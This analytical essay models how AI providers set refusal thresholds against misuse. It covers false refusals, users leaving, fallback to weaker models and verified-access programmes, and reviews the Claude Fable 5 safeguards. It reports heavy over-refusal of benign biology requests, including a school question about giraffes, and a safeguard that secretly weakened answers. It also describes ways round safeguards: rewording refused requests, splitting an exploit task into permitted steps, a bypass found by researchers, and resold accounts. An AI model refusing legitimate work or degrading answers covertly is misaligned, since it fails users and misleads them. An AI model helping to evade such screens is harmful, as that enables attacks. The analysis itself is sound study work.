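Kramár and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they set the threshold for their probe, which screens for requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic and 5 to the share of attacks missed. The corresponding weights in the break-even formula are *b* and *mh*, so their choice is consistent with an *mh* of 0.1*b*. A misuse ratio *m* of 0.0001 and an *h* of 1,000*b* would give that value, though they don't estimate *m*, *b* or *h*.

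### Why most refused requests are benign

To see how many benign requests the rule refuses, suppose a classifier gives every request a score. Benign and misuse scores both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but the average misuse score is 3 standard deviations higher. A score *x* standard deviations above the benign average then has an evidence ratio of

*L* = exp(3*x* − 4.5).

When *L* is 10, the threshold is *x* = 2.27. About 1.2 per cent of benign scores and 77 per cent of misuse scores are above it. Out of a million benign requests and 100 misuse requests, the provider refuses about 11,700 benign requests and 77 misuse requests, or about 150 benign requests for each misuse request it catches.

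The number of benign refusals per misuse request caught is *f*/(*mt*). Test results can make this number look far too small, because test sets usually contain a much larger share of misuse than real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids one common measure of accuracy for this reason, and compares monitors by how much misuse they catch with a false alarm rate below 10 per cent. At a misuse ratio of 0.0001, a provider with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would refuse at least 1,000 benign requests for each misuse request it caught.

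An average false refusal rate can also hide large differences between users, and a security specialist may be wrongly refused much more often than the average suggests. In tests, the probe selected by Kramár and colleagues flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7 per cent of short, benign security questions (such as requests to explain a past break-in), and 11.5 per cent of longer benign conversations about security. They deliberately accept the higher rates, and give false alarms on benign security requests a weight of only 2.

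### Refusing more to avoid a loss

A provider that follows the refusal rule with accurate estimates never does more harm than good, because it answers only requests whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. As misuse increases, the threshold falls and the provider refuses more. At a misuse ratio of 0.01, the rule refuses 23 per cent of benign requests and 99 per cent of misuse, and the net benefit is 0.65*b* per benign request. Without screening, the service would do a net harm of 9*b* per benign request.

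This depends on the provider being well calibrated, meaning its estimated odds of misuse match the real frequencies. If the true ratio were 0.01 but the provider believed it was 0.0001, it would set the threshold too high and lose about 1.3*b* per benign request.

A well-calibrated provider can still fail because it has fixed costs, such as training the model. Suppose these costs equal 70 per cent of the benefit from answering every benign request. An unscreened service could cover them only up to a misuse ratio of 0.0003, while screening would raise that limit to about 0.0065. Above that, some requests would still be worth answering, but too few to cover the fixed costs. In practice, the limit would probably be lower, since users rarely pay the full value of the answers they get.

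With normally distributed scores, some requests always look safe enough to answer, but that may not be true if misusers can imitate ordinary requests. For example, if no request ever had an evidence ratio below 0.05, a provider following the rule would decline every request once the misuse ratio passed 0.02. The service would then close, as Glosten and Milgrom's market does when no price lets the dealer break even.

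### When benign users leave

The analysis so far has treated the number of benign requests as fixed, however many the provider refuses. If false refusals drive benign users away, the misuse ratio rises and the refusal rule becomes stricter. The provider then refuses more benign users, and more of them leave.

This process stops if the product of two elasticities is below one. The first is the percentage fall in benign use when the false refusal rate rises by 1 per cent of its current value. The second is the percentage rise in the false refusal rate when the misuse ratio rises by 1 per cent. If they are 0.6 and 0.7 and the amount of misuse is fixed, a 1 per cent rise in the misuse ratio raises the false refusal rate by 0.7 per cent. That reduces benign use by 0.42 per cent, which raises the misuse ratio by about another 0.42 per cent. The next increase is about 0.18 per cent, and the increases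 keep shrinking. If the product were above one, each increase would be larger than the last.

The loop therefore settles near a given level of refusals if

(elasticity of benign use to *f*) × (elasticity of *f* to *m*) < 1.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies a related loop in services such as speech recognition. Users who get more errors are more likely to leave, so the next version of the system is trained on less data from people like them and makes even more errors for those who remain. The paper's stability condition also requires a small disturbance to shrink from one round to the next. In one example, a classifier starts equally accurate for two groups of 1,000 users. Random fluctuations slightly reduce the size of one group, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from that group is left.

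For the worked example, suppose misuse stays the same but benign use falls as exp(−10*f*), so a false refusal rate of 1 per cent drives away almost a tenth of it. Each round, the provider remeasures the misuse ratio and reapplies the refusal rule. The table shows the results for *h* at 1,000*b*. Net benefit is shown as a share of what the service would be worth if it answered every original benign request and received no misuse.

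| Starting misuse ratio | False refusal rate before anyone leaves | Final false refusal rate | Benign use remaining | Final net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.0005 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 52% | 45% |
| 0.002 | 10.2% | 98% | Less than 0.01% | Almost zero |

At a starting ratio of 0.0001, the product of the elasticities is about 0.11 once the loop settles, so exit makes the screen only slightly stricter. At 0.0005, the product is about 0.42, and nearly half of benign use disappears. At 0.002, the false refusal rate rises from 10 per cent to 18, 25, 33, 43 and 57 per cent in successive rounds, and eventually reaches 98 per cent. Of a million original benign requests, about 57 still arrive, and the provider answers one or two of them.

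The change from a smaller service to a collapse is sudden. The loop settles if the starting ratio is no higher than about 0.00098, and at that ratio the false refusal rate is 22 or 23 per cent. Just above that ratio, the rate climbs to about 95 per cent. A provider whose refusals were rising steadily might have little warning of a collapse.

The false refusal rate can also depend on the service's history. At a starting ratio of 0.0005, the loop can settle at a rate of either 6.5 or 89 per cent. A provider that began with no screen would reach the lower rate, but if a scare pushed the rate above about 58 per cent, the loop would carry it to 89 per cent. James Dow's market model similarly allows two outcomes, a narrow spread or a wide one.

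These results depend on how easily users leave. If benign use fell as exp(−5*f*) instead, the case that collapsed would settle at a false refusal rate of about 16 per cent. Barzykin uses the same exponential form for currency customers, but with a coefficient of at most 0.2. At 0.2, the false refusal rate would rise only from 10.2 to 10.3 per cent. The example also assumes that users come back when refusals fall, but they might not if they had already moved their work to another provider.

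### A better screen

A more accurate classifier catches more misuse with fewer false refusals and weakens the loop. If the average scores are 4 standard deviations apart instead of 3, the case that collapsed settles at a false refusal rate of 4.3 per cent and keeps 65 per cent of benign use. The product of the elasticities there is about 0.23. With this classifier the product never reaches one, so the loop settles at any starting ratio, although the product comes very close to one when the provider refuses about half of benign requests. With enough misuse, the loop could still settle at a very high level of refusals.

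Better separation has a similar effect in *Stay or Stray* (2026), which models a recommendation system with two groups of users who leave if it serves them badly. If the groups differ enough, the system can identify both accurately and eventually keep everyone. It can sometimes keep everyone even when the groups are less distinct. An AI provider has a harder task, because misusers can try to resemble benign users.

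*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's new screen against help with weapons of mass destruction flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't have to become a refusal. If nearly all the flags were false and users reacted as they do in the example, the earlier screen would drive away 3.7 per cent of benign use and the new one 0.5 per cent.

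Falling back to a weaker model can also help. If a benign user still gets a useful answer, the loss from a false flag is less than *b*, and the user has less reason to leave.

### Misusers who retry or give up

Suppose misusers reword and resend 80 per cent of refused requests, and each new version gets an independent score. A screen with a catch rate of 77 per cent would then stop only about 40 per cent of misusers in the end, and it would receive about 2.6 times as many misuse requests. If the provider counted every retry as new misuse, the refusal rule would raise the false refusal rate from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, even before any benign users left.

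Refusing a misuse request prevents less harm if the sender is likely to succeed later. A provider should therefore replace *h* in the refusal rule with the harm that a refusal prevents. If misusers could retry without limit and always succeeded eventually, refusing them would prevent nothing, and every false refusal would turn away an honest user for no benefit. Linking a sender's attempts would help more than screening each one more strictly. Several rewordings of the same refused request from one account are stronger evidence of misuse than any of them alone, although honest users also reword requests.

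Misusers who give up make screening easier. If 60 per cent of them left as soon as screening began, a starting misuse ratio of 0.002 would fall to 0.0008, and the false refusal rate would settle at about 12 per cent instead of continuing to rise. If misusers and benign users left at the same rate, the misuse ratio wouldn't change and there would be no loop, though the service would still shrink.

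### Counting the cost of exit

The provider in the worked example treats each false refusal as the loss of one answer. It ignores the later requests it loses when benign users leave, much as a currency dealer might ignore the shadow cost of a rejection. If benign use falls as exp(−*kf*), a provider that counts this loss should refuse only when

*L* > (*b*/(*hm*)) × (1 + *k*(1 − *f*)).

The 1 stands for the answer that the refused user doesn't get, and the rest is the value of other answers that users no longer request. With *k* at 10 and few refusals, each false refusal loses almost 11*b* in value. The provider therefore needs nearly 11 times as much evidence before it refuses. The table shows the best policy for the same three starting ratios.

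| Starting misuse ratio | False refusal rate | Catch rate | Benign use remaining | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 47% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.0005 | 0.6% | 69% | 94% | 78% |
| 0.002 | 2.4% | 85% | 79% | 46% |

The service now survives at a ratio of 0.002 with the same screen and users. The provider's policy, as well as the amount of misuse, therefore caused the collapse in the earlier table. A provider that reacts to each new misuse ratio without finding out why it rose can end a service worth keeping.

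Under this policy, at a ratio of 0.0005, the provider misses 31 per cent of misuse requests, compared with 7 per cent when it ignores exit. The extra harm is worth accepting only if the benign users who leave lose something close to *b* per request. If they can get equally good answers elsewhere, the provider loses customers with very little loss to society.

### When the harm is much greater

For some requests, the harm from misuse is far more than a thousand times the benefit of an ordinary answer. Suppose *h* is a million times *b*, as it might be for help with a dangerous pathogen, and the misuse ratio is 0.0001. Under the refusal rule, the provider then refuses 51 per cent of benign requests before any users leave, and once they start leaving, the service shrinks to almost nothing.

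With this screen, the provider does best to refuse almost everything on the subject, despite the loss when benign users leave, because even a few missed misuse requests would do more harm than all the benign answers do good. If the average scores of benign and misuse requests were 6 standard deviations apart, however, the provider could keep answering requests on the subject and wrongly refuse about 1.4 per cent of the benign ones.

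*RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent of benign prompts about biological research, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, refused 0.4 per cent. A biologist refused by one model could therefore easily find another that would answer, which makes exit more likely. These rates are for test prompts, though, and biologists' everyday questions may trigger fewer refusals.

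With the screen in the worked example, the rule would produce a refusal rate of 76.6 per cent only if unscreened misuse did about 800 times as much harm as all the benign answers did good. If the average scores were only 1 standard deviation apart, the harm would need to be about 3.4 times the benefit. A very high refusal rate could therefore mean that the provider greatly fears misuse, that it recognises misuse poorly, or that the model learned to refuse without any such calculation.

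This is also a reason to apply the break-even condition to each subject separately. A provider with a low overall false refusal rate could still be losing most of its biologists while its other users notice no problem.

### Why charging everyone more fails

A dealer facing more informed traders can widen the spread. An AI provider could similarly raise its price for every request, but this works badly if misusers value answers more than benign users do.

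Suppose the value of a benign answer to the person requesting it is spread evenly between zero and 2*b*, while misusers would pay up to 20*b*. The misuse ratio is 0.0005, *h* is 1,000*b*, and there is no screen. With no charge, the service has a net benefit of 0.5*b* per original benign request. A charge of *b* drives away half of the benign requests and none of the misuse, so the misuse ratio doubles and the net benefit falls to 0.25*b*. At a charge of 1.5*b*, the service does more harm than good. The provider would have to charge more than 20*b* to deter the misusers, and no benign users would pay that much.

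Even if the money from the charge could compensate the victims, there might not be enough of it. The provider can collect at most about 0.5*b* per original benign request, which just covers the harm at a misuse ratio of 0.0005, so no price would raise enough at twice that ratio.

A higher price helps a dealer more than it helps an AI provider, because the dealer's loss is the difference between the asset's value and the price. On a share worth $11, raising the ask from $3 to $6 cuts the loss to an informed buyer from $8 to $5. Glosten and Milgrom point out that these losses approach zero as the ask rises. An AI provider that charges an extra *b* for a misuse request recovers only a thousandth of the harm.

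Obidzinski and Verdier find the same weakness in their model of honest customers and criminals. In the earlier example, an honest customer would pay at most $100 for the better service, but someone who also made $110 from crime would pay up to $210 if there were no screening. Any price between the two would keep out every honest customer and still attract the criminal.

Combining a general charge with a screen doesn't solve the problem. In the worked example, a starting misuse ratio of 0.0005 led to a false refusal rate of 6.5 per cent. If the provider also charged *b* per request, the remaining benign answers would be worth more on average, which favours a looser screen. But the misuse ratio would double, and the false refusal rate would rise to about 9.2 per cent, so the benign users who stayed would pay more and be refused more often.

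A general charge can still deter people who value each answer less than benign users do. A spammer who needs thousands of messages that each earn almost nothing might give up at a price a business would barely notice, but someone who needs a single answer to complete a weapon would probably pay it.

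## Claude Fable 5: flagged requests go to a weaker model

In the worked example, every benign user who was wrongly refused got no answer at all. Anthropic tried to reduce this loss when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It passed most flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. The older model could answer ordinary questions well but was less useful to an attacker.

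### The launch

Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. At launch, only a small group of vetted organisations could use it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), models this capable could give attackers help they couldn't find elsewhere, and a request that is useful to a security professional may be dangerous when someone else makes it. Fable 5 therefore had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers. Part of the harm from distillation is a commercial loss to the provider.

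The biology screen was especially broad. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked suspicious. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

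In Claude's apps, the switch is automatic and the user sees a notice. Developers whose software uses Claude's programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason by default. They can set up a fallback themselves, as Anthropic explains in the model's system card, a testing report it publishes with each major release. When a request is flagged by mistake, an app user may therefore get a slightly worse answer, while a developer without a fallback may get none.

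Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, to spot attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. It promised not to train new models on this data. Business customers objected. In September, Anthropic offered them a system intended to give the same privacy as keeping no data, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

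### What "under 5 per cent" measures

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests flagged was probably much smaller. If every session had 100 requests and the classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of requests at random, about 5 per cent of sessions would include a flag. With ten requests per session, the flag rate would have to be about 0.5 per cent to produce the same result.

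Cunningham and colleagues published a flag rate of 0.05 per cent, but it comes from an earlier screen that covered only weapons of mass destruction, not from Fable 5.

The session figure, like an average false refusal rate, can hide differences between subjects. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions concerned biology and all 20 fell back to the weaker model, along with 25 of the other 980, the overall rate would be only 4.5 per cent.

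A small outside test found a similar pattern before Anthropic revised the biology screen. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, one at a time.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
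| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| School biology | 15 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between school biology and virology could be chance, but the difference between biology and mathematics is too large to be chance. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a fallback would have given these users an answer, but the software used in the test returned an error instead. If Fable 5 is one of several AI agents working on a larger task, such an error can stop the whole task, and the user may lose far more than one answer.

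Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). His company presumably benefits when customers use several models, so his remark is weak evidence of how common this reaction was.

### A safeguard that users could not see

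The original system card described another safeguard, for requests that seemed aimed at developing a frontier language model (one of the most capable). Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were without telling the user. The topics included AI chip design and the infrastructure for training very large models. Anthropic said it worried that Claude might speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

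Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent 1 per cent of all traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 3 per cent of their requests.

Researchers were angry, especially about the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off, and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did.

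In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's reason for originally hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, and building a robust safeguard takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false alarms for a while.

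Hiding a screen can therefore improve its catch rate for a given false refusal rate, but each false flag may do more damage. A user who sees a fallback can reword the request or try another provider, while one who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks and lose more than *b*. The secrecy also affects people whose requests never trigger the safeguard, because they can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Barclays customers had the same difficulty when the bank's staff blamed rejected trades on a software update.

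### Suspension and the safety margin

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 would have prevented very little harm, since an attacker could get the same help from other models.

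Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Accepting those extra flags may have been worthwhile to get the model back, but it is hard to justify by the harm the classifier prevented.

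Anthropic's broader justification relies on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. If someone finds a small trick that gets past the classifiers, the trick will probably unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic can adjust the margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

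Suppose, in the worked example, that misusers learn to disguise their requests well enough to lower their scores by one standard deviation. The catch rate falls from 77 to 39 per cent. The provider can restore it by lowering the threshold by the same amount, but that margin raises the share of benign requests it flags from 1.2 to 10 per cent.

### What Anthropic later relaxed

The first large reduction in false flags came in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. After the update, Fable 5 could help with everyday health questions, laboratory results, coursework and more clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so Anthropic did not consider the model usable for professional biology research or drug development.

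Anthropic defended the broad launch screen by arguing that developing a precise classifier first would have kept Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months, while a crude one inconvenienced mainly people with questions about biology and chemistry. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary screen, particularly if the fallback model gives useful answers. But the update suggests how imprecise the first screen was, since about 85 per cent of the biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests came from requests it was later willing to let Fable 5 answer.

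The requests that remain blocked are harder to sort into legitimate and harmful. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like this kind of research.

Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. A better fallback reduces the harm from a false flag, even if the classifier makes just as many mistakes. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

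Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the same biology safeguards but relaxed some of the cybersecurity ones. It can look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still can't look for them in compiled programs, a technique Anthropic considers more common among attackers. Axios reports that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

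Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a wider safety margin, because the model is better at cyberattacks, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or if Anthropic now permits some tasks it previously flagged, such as searching source code. The classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

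Anthropic also defines "false positives" more narrowly than the break-even condition defines false refusals. Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that kind of request. If a vaccine researcher's benign virology question is flagged and sent to the weaker model, that flag therefore doesn't count as a false positive. The false refusal rate, *f*, includes such cases, so it is higher than a rate based on Anthropic's definition.

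The same system card reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests in one set of API tests. But Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the result counts the model's own refusals but not the fallbacks.

Anthropic's product page for the latest version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warns that many cybersecurity and biology requests go to less capable models. It directs teams whose legitimate work is affected to verification programmes, including the Cyber Verification Program for security work.

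### Constitutional classifiers

The screens are derived from a method Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and what to block, and uses it to generate training examples for the classifier. To change what the classifier blocks, Anthropic can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain. It did this for the August biology update, after asking experts to comment on the new rules.

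Fable 5.1's cybersecurity screen has two stages, like the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe sends anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the screen combines the two results to decide whether to block. The paper's system needed about a fortieth as much computing as its baseline, which ran a full classifier on every exchange.

Its cost and flag rate show that a narrow screen can be cheap to run and rarely interrupt users. These figures don't apply directly to Fable 5, which screens for much more. A classifier could recognise virology very accurately and still refuse nearly every virologist, because it is designed to flag the whole subject.

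Tests of Fable 5.1 also produced a real case of a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits from the model and never obtained a complete one from it alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a known flaw or explaining how that type of flaw works. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. The testers had to do a lot of manual work, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own.

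### How a fallback changes the threshold

A fallback affects both sides of the refusal rule. Let *d* be the share of the benefit that a benign user loses by getting the weaker model's answer, and *g* the share of the harm that a misuser can still do with it. A false flag now costs *db* instead of *b*, and a correct one prevents (1 − *g*)*h* instead of *h*. The provider should send a request to the weaker model when

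*L* > (*b*/(*hm*)) × *d*/(1 − *g*).

If the weaker answer is worth 80 per cent as much to a benign user and is useless to a misuser, then *d* is 0.2, *g* is zero, and the threshold in the worked example falls from 10 to 2. The screen then flags 4.2 per cent of benign requests instead of 1.2 per cent, and catches 90 per cent of misuse instead of 77 per cent. The combined loss from false flags and missed misuse falls from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent of *b* per benign request.

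The fallback also makes the safety margin easier to justify. After misusers learned to disguise their requests, restoring the catch rate meant flagging about nine more of every hundred benign requests. Refusing those requests outright loses about 9 per cent of *b* per benign request, to prevent harm worth less than 4 per cent. Sending them to the weaker model instead loses less than 2 per cent.

All of this depends on the weaker model losing much less of the benefit than of the harm. If it still lets a misuser do half the harm, the threshold falls only to 4. If *d* is as large as 1 − *g*, the fallback doesn't justify a stricter threshold.

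For the giraffe question, *d* is close to zero because Opus 4.8 can answer it well. A scientist designing a drug may need abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks, so *d* could be close to one. A fallback therefore protects ordinary users well but does much less for the specialists who are most likely to trigger it. On the API, *d* is one for everyone unless the developer has set up a fallback.

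For the fallback to help, users must also mind it less than a refusal. In the worked example, a false refusal rate of 1.2 per cent initially drove away about 11 per cent of benign use. The stricter screen with a fallback drives away about 8 per cent if users react only to the value they lose, but 34 per cent if each switch annoys them as much as a refusal would. Anthropic's apps show a notice at every switch and then keep the conversation on the weaker model, so some users may well react more strongly than the drop in answer quality would justify.

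### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic does not appear to have published a catch rate for live traffic. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on Anthropic's own set of harmful cybersecurity examples, but real attackers may send requests unlike those in the set. The share of sessions with a fallback does not show how much misuse is caught, because nearly all flags may fall on benign requests. With a million benign requests and 100 misuse requests, the stricter screen above would flag about 41,700 benign requests and 90 misuse requests. If it stopped catching misuse altogether, total flags would fall by only about 0.2 per cent.

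The misuse ratio is also missing, and Anthropic may not know it, because it can count only the misuse it finds. Without estimates of that ratio and of the harm, nobody outside the company can tell whether Fable 5's original threshold was too strict.

Anthropic has also given no count of users who left because of the safeguards. Simply comparing usage before and after June would be misleading, because the model was unavailable for almost three weeks and its place in subscription plans changed. The August update offers a better test because it reached Claude's own apps and platform on 6 August and cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock later. If biology users had been leaving because of false flags, their use should have recovered first on Claude's own services. Anthropic and the cloud companies could check this from their records.

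## Verified access for security and biology work

Security testers and vaccine designers who need a stronger model get little help from being switched to a weaker one. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore let some specialists verify their identity and then screen them less strictly. This helps the specialists, but it also changes the mix of people left in the ordinary service.

### What security professionals have to prove

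OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to give more evidence that they defend computer systems. Individuals can verify themselves. Companies can apply for their teams by describing the work they plan to do, and the person applying shows government identification.

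In return, approved users can do work that the model might otherwise refuse, such as testing a system with its owner's permission. SecurityBrief US reports that the highest tiers also give access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on some security tasks. OpenAI still bans stealing passwords, breaking into systems without permission and helping known attackers. Its terms set no deadline for a decision and no retention period, but VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* notes that some abilities may be restricted for customers whose data OpenAI does not keep.

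In October 2026, Anthropic merged its Cyber Verification Program with Project Glasswing, which had let organisations that secure critical software use the company's Mythos models. The table summarises the new tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
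| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

An individual needs a passport or similar document, and perhaps a live selfie. Red Team Access requires much more. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation must show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

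Everyone enrolled has to let Anthropic retain their data, unless their organisation already has an exemption. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

The access tiers differ greatly in what they allow. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports Anthropic's results on a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. The safeguards on the generally available model blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same number as with no safeguards. Anthropic therefore relies on the application process and later monitoring to protect against attacks of this kind by someone misusing Red Team Access.

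Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants and added 150 organisations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI announced an expansion of its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither company appears to have published how many people applied or what share it approved, so outsiders cannot tell how many honest applicants were rejected.

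Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing's approved partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Finding a flaw does little good until somebody fixes it. Todd cites a separate count in which only 202 of 26,153 findings reported by Anthropic were publicly marked as fixed, though that count probably misses some repairs.

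### Routes for biologists

A biologist generally needs an institution to get verified access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations whose research fits their stated mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised scientific education, so a student could qualify through a university. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

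The applicant organisation also has to guard against misuse by its own staff. OpenAI asks for ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These duties address a weakness of identity checks, which a qualified scientist can pass while planning to misuse the laboratory's account.

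Anthropic offers a similar route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research. Approval for security work does not relax the biology safeguards, so a hospital that defends its network and also studies viruses would need a separate approval for each.

### When proof keeps misusers out

Verification separates benign users from misusers completely if

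cost of proof to a benign user < value of access to a benign user

and

cost of proof to a misuser > value of access to a misuser.

Suppose access is worth $5,000 a year to a freelance security tester and $50,000 to an extortionist. A fee high enough to deter the extortionist would also deter the tester. To deter the extortionist but not the tester, the proof required for access has to cost the extortionist at least $45,000 more than it costs the tester. More generally, the difference in costs has to be at least as large as the difference in what access is worth. Li and Shimer's lender faces the same difficulty when applying costs a bad borrower too little.

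Some of Anthropic's requirements are probably much easier for legitimate firms to meet than for criminals. An established testing firm can collect its registration papers, certificates and a client reference in an afternoon. A criminal without such a firm would have to buy one, or register one, wait a year and find two certified testers willing to lend their names. Other evidence is less useful for telling the two apart. For example, a firm can qualify by having been credited with discovering a new vulnerability, but a skilled criminal could find and report one too.

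A passport check is harder to assess, since a criminal with a passport can show it as easily as anyone else. It deters criminals mainly by removing their anonymity. If being caught would lead to a loss worth $200,000 in fines, prison time or lost income, a 30 per cent chance of being caught makes the expected loss $60,000, which is enough to deter the extortionist. At a 10 per cent chance it is only $20,000, and the extortionist applies. An identity check therefore relies partly on data retention, because the provider needs a record of what the named person did. The check may do little to deter someone in a country that never prosecutes such crimes.

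Making users wait is a particularly bad way to test whether they are legitimate. A hospital whose network is under attack may need help the same day, while a criminal can plan months ahead. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that defenders have only a limited time to strengthen their systems before powerful attack tools become widely available. If so, a long queue for verification uses up some of that time and reduces the benefit of verification.

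The provider can also reject misusers who do apply. If it approved only one in five, the extortionist's expected gain from one application would fall from $50,000 to $10,000. But Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If each attempt had the same independent chance, a misuser who applied up to five times would have about a 67 per cent chance of being approved. Linking repeated applications matters for the same reason as linking reworded requests.

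### Stolen and resold accounts

A misuser who can buy somebody else's access doesn't need to pass the check, so the separation condition should use the cost of the cheapest way to get access. Suppose faking a testing firm would cost the extortionist $60,000, but an approved tester would rent out an account for anything above $8,000, the tester's expected loss from being caught. Both would gain from any price between $8,000 and $50,000, and the application process would no longer keep the extortionist out.

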